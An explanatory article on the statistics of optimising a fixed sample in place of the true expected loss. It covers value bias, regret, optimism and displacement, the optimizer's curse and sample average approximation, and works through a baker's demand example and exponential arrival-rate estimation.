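# Optimising a Small Fixed Sample in Place of the True Objective

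## The expected loss and its average over a fixed batch

Machine learning, statistics and operations research all try to choose the solution with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over circumstances that nobody can predict individually. The learner (the person or program that makes the choice) can rarely compute that average, so it collects a limited number of examples and picks the solution with the lowest average loss over those. The two averages nearly agree when there are many examples, but when the learner uses the same few throughout, the solution partly fits the quirks of those examples. The learner then underestimates the solution's expected loss and misses a solution that would have been better.

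Take a baker who decides every evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. An unsold loaf wastes flour, and a missing loaf loses a sale. The *per-sample loss* ℓ(θ, x) is the cost of solution θ on one example x, here the cost of baking θ loaves on a day when customers want x. The solution can also be a rule. A *policy* maps what a system observes to what it does, as in "bake 80 loaves, and 20 more if the forecast is dry", and θ then stands for the parameters of the rule, 80 and 20. The *true objective* is the expected per-sample loss over the whole distribution of examples,

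L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)],

which for the baker is the average daily cost over all the days that might come. Its minimiser is θ*. The *batch objective* is the average over n fixed examples,

L_n(θ) = (1/n) [ℓ(θ, x₁) + … + ℓ(θ, x_n)],

for instance the average cost over the last four days in the baker's notebook. Its minimiser is θ̂ ("theta hat"), and θ̂ is what the learner actually gets.

There are two reasons for settling for L_n. Usually the learner has only data from an unknown distribution, as Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) describe in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*. But even when the distribution is known, the expectation can be impossible to compute. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, considers a problem with 100 independent random quantities, each with three possible values. The exact expectation is a sum over 3¹⁰⁰ scenarios,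 which no computer can carry out. A planner can choose how many scenarios to simulate, but each extra one makes the optimisation problem harder to solve. Khalid and Sturt (2025), in *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation*, address this difficulty for shops that must decide which products to offer. On one problem with more than 3,000 products and more than 300 sampled customers, an early method took a week and theirs takes about 18 seconds.

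The batch objective is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that the learner optimises in place of the true objective. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to the goal once someone optimises it, applies to many kinds of proxy. The batch objective is unusually tractable because more examples improve it. However, *misspecification*, an error in the loss, model or reward, remains however many examples the learner draws. For example, if the baker's cost formula leaves out customers who never return after finding an empty shelf, even a thousand days of records will not correct the omission.

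### Choosing and scoring on the same examples

If the learner fixes θ before seeing the batch, L_n(θ) is an unbiased estimate of L(θ). It may be too high or too low on a given batch, but its average over all possible batches is L(θ). This is because each example comes from the same distribution and θ does not depend on any of them, so each term ℓ(θ, x_i) has expectation L(θ), and so does their average.

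The estimate can also be quite precise. Bottou and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation. For a classifier's error rate on 1,000 examples, the inequality puts the batch figure within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. They add that this bound is not enough for machine learning, because the prediction function is "not a fixed function" but is varied by the learner. Their extreme case is a classifier that memorises the label of every document in the batch and answers arbitrarily on all others, so its batch loss is zero however badly it does on new documents.

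θ̂ violates the condition that θ does not depend on the examples, because the learner chose it for its low loss on those examples. L_n(θ̂) is therefore lower, on average, than the true objective at θ̂. A *held-out set* consists of examples that the learner keeps out of the optimisation and uses only to estimate the true objective. θ̂ does not depend on these examples, so the condition holds for them.

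### A batch of four numbers

A small case shows all of this with arithmetic that fits on a napkin. Let the baker measure demand as a deviation from its long-run mean, in some convenient unit, so that x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let θ be the corresponding deviation in loaves baked, and let the cost grow with the square of the miss:

ℓ(θ, x) = (θ − x)²/2.

The true objective is then L(θ) = (θ² + 1)/2. The best solution is θ* = 0, with a true loss of 0.5. That 0.5 comes from the day-to-day variation in demand, and no choice of θ removes it.

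The baker knows none of this and has four days on record: 0.9, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.3. The mean of these numbers minimises the average squared miss, so θ̂ = 2.4/4 = 0.6. The misses are 0.3, −0.8, 0.8 and −0.3, and their squares add up to 1.46, so the batch loss is 1.46/8 = 0.1825. The true loss at θ̂ is (0.36 + 1)/2 = 0.68, while the lowest possible true loss is 0.5. The baker therefore expects an average loss of 0.1825 a day, but the actual average will be 0.68.

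Only part of the gap comes from optimisation. On the same four days θ* would have scored 0.3625, also below its true loss of 0.5, because the days were rather calm. Other batches give θ* a loss that is too high, and these errors average out to zero. The further drop from 0.3625 to 0.1825 comes from optimisation. It can never be a rise on any batch, because θ̂ by definition has the lowest loss on its own batch.

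### Value bias, regret, optimism and displacement

Four quantities describe the error from optimising a fixed batch instead of the true objective. *Value bias* is L(θ*) minus the expected minimum of the batch objective, which is how far the lowest batch loss falls below the lowest achievable true loss on average. *Regret* is L(θ̂) − L(θ*), the extra true loss from using the batch solution instead of the optimum. *Optimism* is the expected value of L(θ̂) − L_n(θ̂), the gap between the batch solution's true loss and its batch loss. *Displacement* is the average of θ̂ over possible batches, minus θ*.

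Three of them obey an identity. Subtract L(θ*) and add it back:

L(θ̂) − L_n(θ̂) = [L(θ̂) − L(θ*)] + [L(θ*) − L_n(θ̂)].

The first bracket is regret, and the second has value bias as its expectation. Averaging over batches gives

optimism = expected regret + value bias.

Shapiro uses the same split to test a candidate solution. Once the value bias is known to be positive, an estimate of the left side gives an upper bound on the regret. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, showed that the expected minimum of the batch objective never exceeds the true minimum and moves towards it as n grows.

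In the baker's problem, every term can be computed exactly. The mean of four draws has variance 1/4, so the expected regret is half that, 0.125. The expected minimum of the batch objective is 0.375, so the value bias is also 0.125.

| Gap | On the batch above | Average over all batches of four |
|---|---|---|
| L(θ*) − L_n(θ̂) | 0.3175 | 0.125 (value bias) |
| L(θ̂) − L(θ*) | 0.18 | 0.125 (expected regret) |
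| L(θ̂) − L_n(θ̂) | 0.4975 | 0.25 (optimism) |
| θ̂ − θ* | 0.6 | 0 (displacement) |

In the last row, displacement is zero because θ̂ is as likely to land above θ* as below it, yet almost every batch gives the baker a worse solution than θ*. Errors that cancel across batches the baker never saw don't improve the solution from the one batch the baker has. Displacement can also be nonzero. If the baker also fits the variance of demand by maximum likelihood (choosing the normal curve under which the four records are most probable), the fitted variance averages 0.75, while the true value is 1.

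Value bias can also occur without regret. Suppose the baker compares two flour suppliers whose true costs happen to be equal. Either choice has zero regret, but the supplier that looks cheaper over four deliveries will on average look cheaper than it is. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates this distinction with a decision tree in which someone faces one of several situations and must choose between two options in each. Picking the option with the higher estimated payoff is a good decision, but it is a mistake to then average those winning estimates and treat the result as the value of the whole tree. One reader of the post found this hard to reconcile with the rule that an average of conditional averages is the overall average. The two are consistent because the chosen option depends on the sampled data and is therefore random.

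### Fixed batches and fresh sampling

Small batches are common in machine learning, and most don't cause this problem. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, computes the slope of the loss on a few examples, takes a small step downhill, and draws a new batch. Because the current θ is fixed before the new draw, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, each step uses an unbiased estimate of the slope of an ordinary average loss, even if the batch is a single example. Smaller batches make the steps noisier but don't change the function being minimised.

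Which function a learner optimises depends on where its examples come from. A *fixed batch* is a set of examples that the learner draws once and uses for the whole optimisation; under *fresh sampling* it draws new examples for every step. Bottou and colleagues explain that a learner optimises the average loss L_n if it picks examples at random, with replacement, from a finite training set, and the expected loss L if it picks them from the underlying distribution. A learner that goes through a training set once without repeats can be described as optimising either, but only until the examples run out.

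With the loss above, the slope on one example is θ − x. If the learner shrinks its steps as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, θ is always the running mean of the draws. After 0.9, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.3, θ is 0.6, which is the batch solution. If the learner keeps drawing new days, θ drifts towards 0, but if it cycles through the same four, θ returns to 0.6 at the end of every pass. Bottou and colleagues point out that a training set made of ten copies of a smaller set has the same minimiser as the smaller set, so forty records that repeat these four days ten times would also give 0.6.

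How much harm a second pass does is not settled. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) constructed problems in which one pass achieves the best possible guarantee, but a second pass at the same step size can raise the regret to a level that does not shrink however large n is. During the first pass each example is new to the learner. After it, θ can hold a record of the whole training set, and later steps can move towards a solution that suits only that set. This is a worst case, in which the losses have kinks and the solution has some 500 parameters per example, and the paper leaves the corresponding question for smooth losses open. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) gives guarantees for several passes over the data that are comparable to the known ones for stochastic gradient methods,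 and perhaps better. *Reducing Runtime by Recycling Samples* (2016) reports that extra passes typically reduce the error on new examples in practice. A few passes over a large set are therefore often worthwhile. The problem that the four numbers illustrate arises when an optimiser runs on a small set until it can improve no further on that set.

### Names in different fields

Statistics and machine learning call the true objective the expected risk or population risk, the batch objective the empirical risk, and the method *empirical risk minimisation*. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik presents it as a general principle with least squares and maximum likelihood as special cases. He also shows that for the method to work in the limit of many examples, the batch objective must approach the true one uniformly over all candidate solutions, not just for each candidate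 separately. Lecture notes such as *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) still use these terms.

Operations researchers call the same procedure *sample average approximation*. Shapiro classifies it as "exterior" sampling, where the analyst draws the sample first and then solves an ordinary deterministic problem. "Interior" methods renew or update the sample while the algorithm runs.

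In decision analysis, the resulting disappointment is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Because the decision maker is maximising a value instead of minimising a loss, the winning estimate is too high on average, not too low. An example of Shapiro's shows how drastic the selection can be. An investor who cares only about expected wealth should put everything into the asset with the highest expected return. If the expectations are replaced with averages over a few recorded months, the investor puts everything into the asset with the best record, which may just be the luckiest. Auction theory describes a similar effect, the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins with the lowest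 bid has probably underestimated the cost.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, connect these literatures and treat the optimizer's curse as closely related to overfitting. The word "bias" has different meanings across these literatures. Shapiro uses it for value bias, whereas the "optimistic bias" of Iyengar and colleagues, like the disappointment of Smith and Winkler, is optimism, which includes the regret. In the baker's problem, the value bias is 0.125 and the optimism is 0.25.

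## Why the best score on the batch is too good

The baker's value bias of 0.125 came from one particular loss and one particular distribution of demand, but its sign did not depend on either. On average, the lowest batch loss is never higher than the lowest true loss. The proof takes two lines. θ̂ has the lowest loss on its own batch, so no other solution beats it there, and that includes θ*:

L_n(θ̂) ≤ L_n(θ*).

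Averaging both sides over all possible batches gives

E[L_n(θ̂)] ≤ E[L_n(θ*)] = L(θ*).

The equality holds because θ* does not depend on the batch. Iyengar and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of several minima is at most the minimum of the average.

The result needs very few assumptions. Mak and colleagues point out that the loss need not be smooth or convex and that the solution may consist of whole numbers. The examples need not be independent either. For instance, a planner may draw a set number of scenarios from each part of the distribution, as long as the batch loss of every fixed solution stays unbiased. The value bias is zero only if θ* has the lowest batch loss on practically every batch. Otherwise the minimum is below L_n(θ*) on some batches and never above it on others, so the differences can't cancel out.

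### Favourable errors

The batch loss of a solution is its true loss plus an error. For a solution fixed in advance, the error averages zero across batches. The learner can measure only the sum, so choosing the lowest sum favours solutions with a low true loss, but it also favours solutions whose error on this batch happens to be negative.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a small example of Smith and Winkler's, restated here in terms of losses. Two options have the same true loss, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be one unit too low or one unit too high. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too low, in which case the learner picks an option whose estimate is too low. Both estimates are too high only 25% of the time. The chosen option's estimate is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 units too low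 on average, although each estimate is right on average.

Mak and colleagues explain the bias as "inside information". A solution to the true problem has to hedge against everything that might happen, while a solution to the batch problem only has to suit the n things that did happen. With n = 1 there is nothing left to hedge against. A baker who minimises the loss on a single recorded day chooses that day's demand, so the batch loss is zero and the value bias is the whole 0.5. Operations researchers call this case the "wait-and-see" bound, because the baker would lose nothing if it were possible to wait for the customers before baking. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) similarly attributes the bias to a sample that covers only part of the possible outcomes, but that is not the whole explanation. If demand could only be 1 above or 1 below its mean, a hundred days of records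 would almost certainly contain both outcomes, yet the value bias would still be 0.005, because the proportions in the records are slightly off.

The same bias appears when someone samples part of a problem instead of a set of examples. Bei and Wu (2026), in *The Optimizer's Windfall*, call it the "hindsight gain" and illustrate it with a triangle. The task is to divide the corners of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. This is a maximisation, so the bias is upward. The best division of a triangle cuts two of its three edges. Suppose someone keeps each corner with probability 1/2, solves the problem on the corners that remain, and multiplies the answer by four, because each edge survives with probability 1/4. For any division fixed in advance, the scaled count of cut edges is right on average. But the solver can pick a different division for each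 sample. When exactly two corners remain, it can always cut the edge between them, although no single division of the triangle cuts all three edges. The estimate therefore averages 2.5, while the true maximum is 2.

### Adding examples to the batch

The value bias cannot grow as the batch grows. Mak and colleagues prove this by leaving out one example at a time, and they note that Norkin and colleagues verified the result independently. Take a batch of n + 1 examples and form n + 1 smaller batches, each of which omits a different example. Write L⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ for the batch objective without example i. Every example appears in exactly n of the smaller batches, so the average of their objectives is L_{n+1}. Hence

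min L_{n+1} = min (1/(n+1)) [L⁽⁻¹⁾ + … + L⁽⁻ⁿ⁻¹⁾] ≥ (1/(n+1)) [min L⁽⁻¹⁾ + … + min L⁽⁻ⁿ⁻¹⁾].

The inequality holds because a single solution has to serve all the smaller batches before the inequality sign, whereas after it each smaller batch gets a solution of its own. Each smaller batch is also an ordinary batch of n examples. Averaging over all possible examples therefore gives

E[min L_{n+1}] ≥ E[min L_n].

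The expected minimum never decreases as n increases. Since L(θ*) is fixed, the gap between the two never grows.

The baker's four days, 0.9, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.3, illustrate this step. Without 0.9 or without 0.3, the lowest batch loss on the other three days is 0.223. Without −0.2 or without 1.4, it is 0.101. These four minima average 0.162, which is below the minimum of 0.1825 for all four days. Two of them are above 0.1825, so adding a day to a particular record can lower the minimum, and the guarantee holds only for the average. In this problem the value bias is exactly 1/(2n), which is 0.167 for three days and 0.125 for four.

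Expected regret has no such guarantee and can rise as the sample grows. Suppose the baker has a flour supplier with a known price and is considering another, whose deliveries cost 1 more with probability 0.9 and 5 less with probability 0.1. The new supplier costs 0.4 more on average, so the baker should stay. The baker wrongly switches 10% of the time after one trial delivery and 19% of the time after two, because one cheap delivery outweighs one expensive one. The second delivery reduces the value bias from 0.5 to 0.41, as the theorem requires, but raises the expected regret from 0.04 to 0.076.

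### Three options of equal value

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler calculate the effect for three options that all have a true value of zero. An option's true value is what an analyst with unlimited time and money would find. The three estimates are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The decision maker takes the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, so someone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. With the signs reversed, the lowest of three estimated losses averages −0.85 when the true loss is zero.

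Ben-Haim derives the distribution behind this figure. The highest of the three estimates is below v only if all three are. The probability of this is Φ(v)³, where Φ(v) is the probability that one standard normal variable is below v. At v = 0 this is 1/8, so the highest estimate is too favourable seven times out of eight.

Smith and Winkler's proof that the expected disappointment (the optimism) cannot be negative, rewritten for losses, is a chain of two inequalities:

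L(θ̂) − L_n(θ̂) ≥ L(θ*) − L_n(θ̂) ≥ L(θ*) − L_n(θ*).

On average, the first expression is the optimism, the middle one is the value bias and the last is zero. The first step drops the regret, and the second holds because θ̂ has the lowest batch loss. When all the options are equally good, the regret is zero, so in the three-option case 0.85 is both the optimism and the value bias. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them.

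### More options and more examples

The calculation extends to any number of tied options. Let m_k be the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for it, with code to evaluate it numerically:

m_k = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density. If the per-sample loss of each option has standard deviation σ, its average over n independent examples has standard deviation σ/√n. The errors simply scale, so

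value bias = m_k σ/√n.

| Tied options, k | n = 1 | n = 25 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

*Value bias in units of σ, for options with equal true losses and independent normal errors.*

Each additional option adds less to the bias than the one before. The second option adds 0.56 to m_k, while the tenth adds only about 0.05. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the upper bound √(2 ln k), which shows how slowly m_k grows but is much too high when k is small (1.48 instead of 0.85 for three options). Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles the bias, and a learner can cancel that increase with about 4.4 times as many examples. To keep the bias below a tenth of σ, the learner needs 72 examples for three options and about 1,050 for a thousand.

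These errors are sizeable by the standards of machine learning. Suppose a thousand classifiers are each wrong on 30% of new cases, and each is tested on 400 cases. The loss on one case is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so σ is about 0.46. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the best of them will show an error rate of around 22.6%, more than seven points too low, even though it is no better than the rest. The same thing happens whether the 400 cases come from the training data or from a held-out set, if the learner uses them to pick the winner.

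The table assumes normal errors. Averages over many examples are close to normal, but the approximation is worst in the far tail for small batches, and the far tail matters most when k is large. For example, if each loss is equally likely to be 1 or −1, then σ is 1 and the lowest loss on a single example cannot fall below −1, however many options there are. The table's figure of 3.24 is far too large in that case.

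### Options that share their errors

The figures in the table also depend on the errors of different options being unrelated. They are usually related when a learner scores every option on the same batch, because an easy batch raises all the scores. In the example with two options and errors of one unit, perfectly correlated errors make both estimates too low half of the time and too high the other half. The winning estimate is then right on average, and the bias of 0.5 disappears. If the errors are perfectly opposed, one estimate is always too high by one unit, and the bias doubles to 1.

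For normal errors with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair of options, the reduction has an exact formula. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) writes each variable as

Xᵢ = √ρ Z₀ + √(1−ρ) Zᵢ,

with Z₀ common to all the options and the Zᵢ independent. Z₀ moves every estimate by the same amount, so it has no influence on which option wins, and its own average is zero. Only the Zᵢ contribute to the bias, which shrinks by the factor √(1−ρ). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to obtain the moments of the ordered variables from the independent case, for negative correlations too. With ρ = 0.75 the bias halves, and a thousand options then produce about as much of it as twelve independent ones. The common part still makes the winning score less reliable on any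 single batch, since it can push all the scores up or down together.

Correlation also helps to explain why the baker, who can choose any real number θ and so has infinitely many options, does not face an infinite bias. Write x̄ for the mean of the recorded demands. The batch loss expands to

L_n(θ) = θ²/2 − θx̄ + (x₁² + … + x_n²)/(2n).

The last term depends only on how much the recorded days varied, so it is the same for every number of loaves. Only −θx̄ lets the baker exploit the batch, and its effect is nearly the same for two similar values of θ. Moving θ far from zero to exploit the batch further raises the true loss by θ²/2. The batch loss is lowest at θ = x̄, where it is x̄²/2 lower than at θ = 0, or 1/(2n) lower on average.

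Bei and Wu prove a similar result for graphs. A graph with N corners has 2^(N−1) possible divisions into two groups, and if their errors were all independent, the bias would keep growing with N. But many divisions differ in the placement of only a few corners, so they share most of their cut edges. Relative to N², the bias of the sampled estimate has an upper bound that depends only on the expected number of sampled corners, q, and falls as 1/√q. Estimating the bias from the number of available solutions alone can therefore greatly exaggerate it.

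### Options that really differ

When options differ in true loss, a lucky error is less likely to change the winner. Smith and Winkler spread their three true values out to −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the noise the same. An error in their simulation made the disappointments they printed for this case wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*. At Δ = 1 the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. The original figure of 0.85 for tied options was correct. Separation does reduce the disappointment, as the paper concluded, but much more slowly than it had suggested.

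The original numbers are still informative because they nearly equal the value bias. Calculated directly, the value bias is 0.22 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 2, the same as the printed figures. Subtracting the value bias from the corrected disappointment gives the expected regret.

| Separation, Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Optimism | Value bias | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
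| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The value bias falls quickly as the options move apart. The optimism falls more slowly, because a wrong choice now costs something. (At Δ = 0 the "best option" is just one of three equals, which is why the chance of choosing it is a third.)

Whether a difference is large depends on the batch size n, because the noise in an average shrinks as n grows. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Optimization via Bootstrap Aggregating* (Lam and Qian, 2018) gives the large-batch limit of the error in the batch minimum, multiplied by √n. When there is a single best solution and the loss is well behaved, the limit is a normal distribution centred on zero. When several solutions are equally good, the limit is the lowest of several normal variables, which is below zero on average unless the variables are always equal. The value bias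 therefore typically shrinks as 1/√n when options are tied, as in the table, and usually shrinks faster when the optimum is unique.

The score is most misleading when the options are equally good, as with the baker's two equally costly suppliers, even though choosing either one does no harm. If a solution performs worse on new examples than it did on the batch, its batch score was inflated. To know whether it was a bad choice, one would also have to find out how the rejected options perform on new examples.

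## How far the learned solution lies from the true optimum

When θ can vary continuously, the error from optimising the sample depends on how sharply the true objective curves upwards near θ* and how much the slope of the per-sample loss varies there between examples. In a regular problem, these two features are enough to predict the typical distance from θ̂ to θ*, the expected regret and the value bias. A problem is regular if the loss is smooth, the true objective has a single minimiser with positive curvature, and there are far more examples than parameters. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, consider conditions like these mild in practice. Linear and logistic regression satisfy them unless some inputs duplicate others or take extreme values too often.

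### From the slope at θ* to the distance

With a single parameter, let H be the curvature (the second derivative) of L at θ*, and let J be the variance of the per-sample slope ℓ′(θ*, x). The slope g of the batch objective at θ* is the average of n per-sample slopes. The true objective is flat at θ*, so g is zero on average, but its variance across batches is J/n.

The batch objective has its minimum at θ̂, so its slope there is zero. Between θ* and θ̂ the slope changes by roughly the curvature times the distance:

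0 = L_n′(θ̂) ≈ g + L_n″(θ*)(θ̂ − θ*).

The curvature of the batch objective is itself an average over n examples, so it is close to H when n is large. Putting H in its place and solving gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −g/H.

For the baker's four-day sample, the batch slope at θ* = 0 is −0.6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula gives θ̂ = 0.6. The formula is exact here because the squared loss has the same curvature at every θ and on every example.

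With several parameters, g becomes the batch gradient at θ* (a vector of slopes), H the matrix of second derivatives and J the covariance matrix of the per-sample gradients. The same steps lead to

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹g.

Since g is an average of n independent terms, its typical size shrinks as 1/√n, and so does the distance between θ̂ and the true optimum. With one parameter, the standard deviation of θ̂ is about √J/(H√n). With several parameters, the covariance matrix of θ̂ is about H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, and the distribution of θ̂ approaches a normal distribution as n grows.

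A learner cannot avoid this distance by using the same examples more cleverly, at least in the limit of many examples. Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, restate a known lower bound: no method can achieve a mean squared distance below tr(H⁻¹JH⁻¹)/n in that limit, if it also has to work for distributions very close to the true one. (The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.)

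Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014) point out in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning* that an approximate minimiser has the same leading 1/√n behaviour as the exact minimiser θ̂, provided its batch loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n.

### Regret and value bias

Close to θ*, the true objective is nearly a parabola with curvature H. Its height at θ̂ above the minimum is therefore

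L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≈ H(θ̂ − θ*)²/2 ≈ g²/(2H).

The average of g² is J/n, so the expected regret is about J/(2Hn). With several parameters it is

expected regret ≈ tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n).

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, derive the same expression for a decision maker who maximises a reward. The batch solution then earns less on new data than the best solution, by an amount that depends on the variance of the solution and the curvature of the reward.

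The same approximation gives the value bias. The batch objective is also nearly a parabola with curvature H, but its minimum is at θ̂, so moving from θ̂ back to θ* raises the batch loss by the same g²/(2H). On the baker's four days, this rise and the regret are both 0.18. The average batch loss at θ* is L(θ*), so the expected minimum of the batch objective is about tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n) below L(θ*). The value bias therefore shrinks as 1/n in a regular problem, compared with 1/√n for tied options.

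If H halves while J stays the same, the typical distance and the expected regret both double. Regret depends on the square of the distance, but it doesn't quadruple because an error of a given size adds half as much regret when the curvature is halved. Each extra parameter adds to the trace. A baker who sets the quantities of 20 kinds of bread, with separate demands of variance 1 each, has an expected regret of 20/(2n) and needs 20 times as many days of records to match the expected regret for one kind.

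These are averages over batches, and single batches vary widely. When θ̂ is normally distributed around θ*, as it is for the baker with one kind of bread, 5% of batches produce more than 3.84 times the expected regret. With four days of records, the expected regret is 0.125 a day, but one baker in twenty would have a regret above 0.48 a day.

### Optimism and Theorem 1

Adding the expected regret to the value bias gives

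optimism ≈ tr(H⁻¹J)/n.

This is a special case of Theorem 1 of Iyengar and colleagues, which also covers learners who fit a model of the data first and then choose the best decision under that model. In the notation used here, the average gap between true loss and batch loss is

−E[∇ℓ(θ*, x)ᵀ IF(x)]/n,

up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. IF(x) is the *influence function*, which measures how strongly the example x pulls the solution in its own direction. For a learner who simply minimises the batch objective without constraints, it is −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, x). Inserting this gives E[∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ]/n, which equals tr(H⁻¹J)/n.

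Intuitively, the theorem holds because each example moves θ̂ by about IF(x)/n, which lowers the loss on that same example. A new example did not influence θ̂, so its loss gets no such reduction. For the baker, a day with demand x moves θ̂ by x/4, which lowers the loss on that day by about x²/4. Since x² averages 1, the average reduction is 0.25, which is the optimism of the four-day batch.

If the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability and the model is correct, H and J are equal. The trace is then the number of parameters, p, and the optimism is about p/n. This is the correction used in the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models. Iyengar and colleagues generalise it into a correction for decisions that doesn't require the model to be correct. When the model is wrong, H and J usually differ, and p/n can overestimate or underestimate the optimism.

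### Scatter and displacement

The approximation −H⁻¹g has mean zero, so it describes only the *scatter* of θ̂, the spread of batch solutions around their average. The *displacement*, the gap between that average and θ*, comes from the terms the approximation drops.

To find it for one parameter, write d for θ̂ − θ* and h for L_n″(θ*) − H, the amount by which the curvature of the batch objective exceeds the true curvature. Let L‴ be the third derivative of the true objective at θ*. Keeping one more term in the expansion of the slope gives

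0 ≈ g + (H + h)d + L‴d²/2.

Dividing by H and rearranging gives

d ≈ −g/H − hd/H − L‴d²/(2H).

The two corrections are small, so it is accurate enough to use −g/H for the d inside them:

d ≈ −g/H + gh/H² − L‴g²/(2H³).

Now average over batches. The term in g disappears. The mean of gh is Cov(ℓ′, ℓ″)/n, because errors on different examples are independent, and the mean of g² is J/n. Hence

displacement ≈ [Cov(ℓ′, ℓ″)/H² − L‴J/(2H³)]/n.

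The covariance term is positive when examples with a positive slope at θ* also tend to have higher curvature. Batches that push θ̂ below θ* then tend to have higher curvature, so θ̂ moves only a short way, while batches that push it above θ* tend to have lower curvature, so it moves further. On average, θ̂ is therefore too high.

The L‴ term reflects the asymmetry of the true objective. If L‴ is negative, the curvature falls as θ increases, so the valley is flatter on the right. Slopes of equal size then move θ̂ further right than left. In general, this term moves the average solution towards the flatter side.

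For the loss ℓ = (θ − x)²/2, the curvature is 1 for every example and every θ, so both terms are zero and there is no displacement. But if demand has variance σ², then J = σ² and the expected regret is still σ²/(2n).

Displacement can occur even when the loss is quadratic. Suppose a learner predicts y from x, where y is θ₀x plus noise and x is standard normal, with the loss (y − θx)²/2 + λθ²/2. This is *ridge regression*, in which the second term penalises large values of θ, and the minimiser of the penalised true objective is θ* = θ₀/(1 + λ). L‴ is zero, but if θ₀ is positive, examples with x far from zero both push θ up and have high curvature, so the upward moves are shorter. The formula gives a displacement of −2λθ₀/((1 + λ)³n), which matches the result of Rosenblatt and Nadler for one parameter. The displacement is zero when there is no penalty (λ = 0).

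The derivation requires more smoothness than the regret formula does. For a general version with many parameters, Kosmidis and Lunardon (2020), in *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions*, assume that the slope of each per-sample loss can be differentiated four times near θ*, and that various averages of these derivatives behave well as n grows. Zhang and colleagues show with an example that a jump in the curvature exactly at θ* can make the displacement as large as order 1/√n.

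### Estimating how fast customers arrive

Suppose the baker also wants to know how fast customers arrive, and times the gaps between them. If customers arrive independently at a steady rate, the gaps follow an exponential distribution. Choose the unit of time so that the mean gap is 1, and let θ be the arrival rate. The probability density of a gap x is θe^(−θx), and its negative logarithm is the loss

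ℓ(θ, x) = θx − ln θ.

The true objective, L(θ) = θ − ln θ, is minimised at θ* = 1. The batch objective is θx̄ − ln θ, where x̄ is the mean of the recorded gaps. Its slope, x̄ − 1/θ, is zero at the minimiser θ̂ = 1/x̄.

The sample mean gap x̄ is right on average, but the estimated rate 1/x̄ is too high on average. If the true mean gap is 1, an x̄ of 0.8 gives a rate of 1.25, which is 0.25 too high, while an x̄ of 1.2 gives a rate of 0.83, which is only 0.17 too low.

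At θ*, H and J are both 1 and L‴ is −2. The curvature of the per-sample loss is 1/θ² for every example, so the covariance term is zero. The formula therefore predicts a displacement of 1/n, due entirely to the asymmetry of the loss around its minimum.

For this loss the exact answers are also available. The average of θ̂ is n/(n − 1), so the displacement is 1/(n − 1). The lowest batch loss is 1 + ln x̄, which gives

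value bias = ln n − ψ(n),

where ψ(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) − 0.5772 is the digamma function at a whole number n. The optimism is 1/(n − 1), and the expected regret is the optimism minus the value bias. Optimism and displacement coincide here only because θ̂x̄ is always 1, which makes the gap between true and batch loss equal to θ̂ − 1.

| Quantity | Approximation | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
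|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of θ̂ | 1 + 1/n | 1.250 | 1.111 | 1.053 | 1.020 |
| Standard deviation of θ̂ | 1/√n | 0.722 | 0.393 | 0.248 | 0.147 |
| Expected regret | 1/(2n) | 0.147 | 0.0603 | 0.0274 | 0.0104 |
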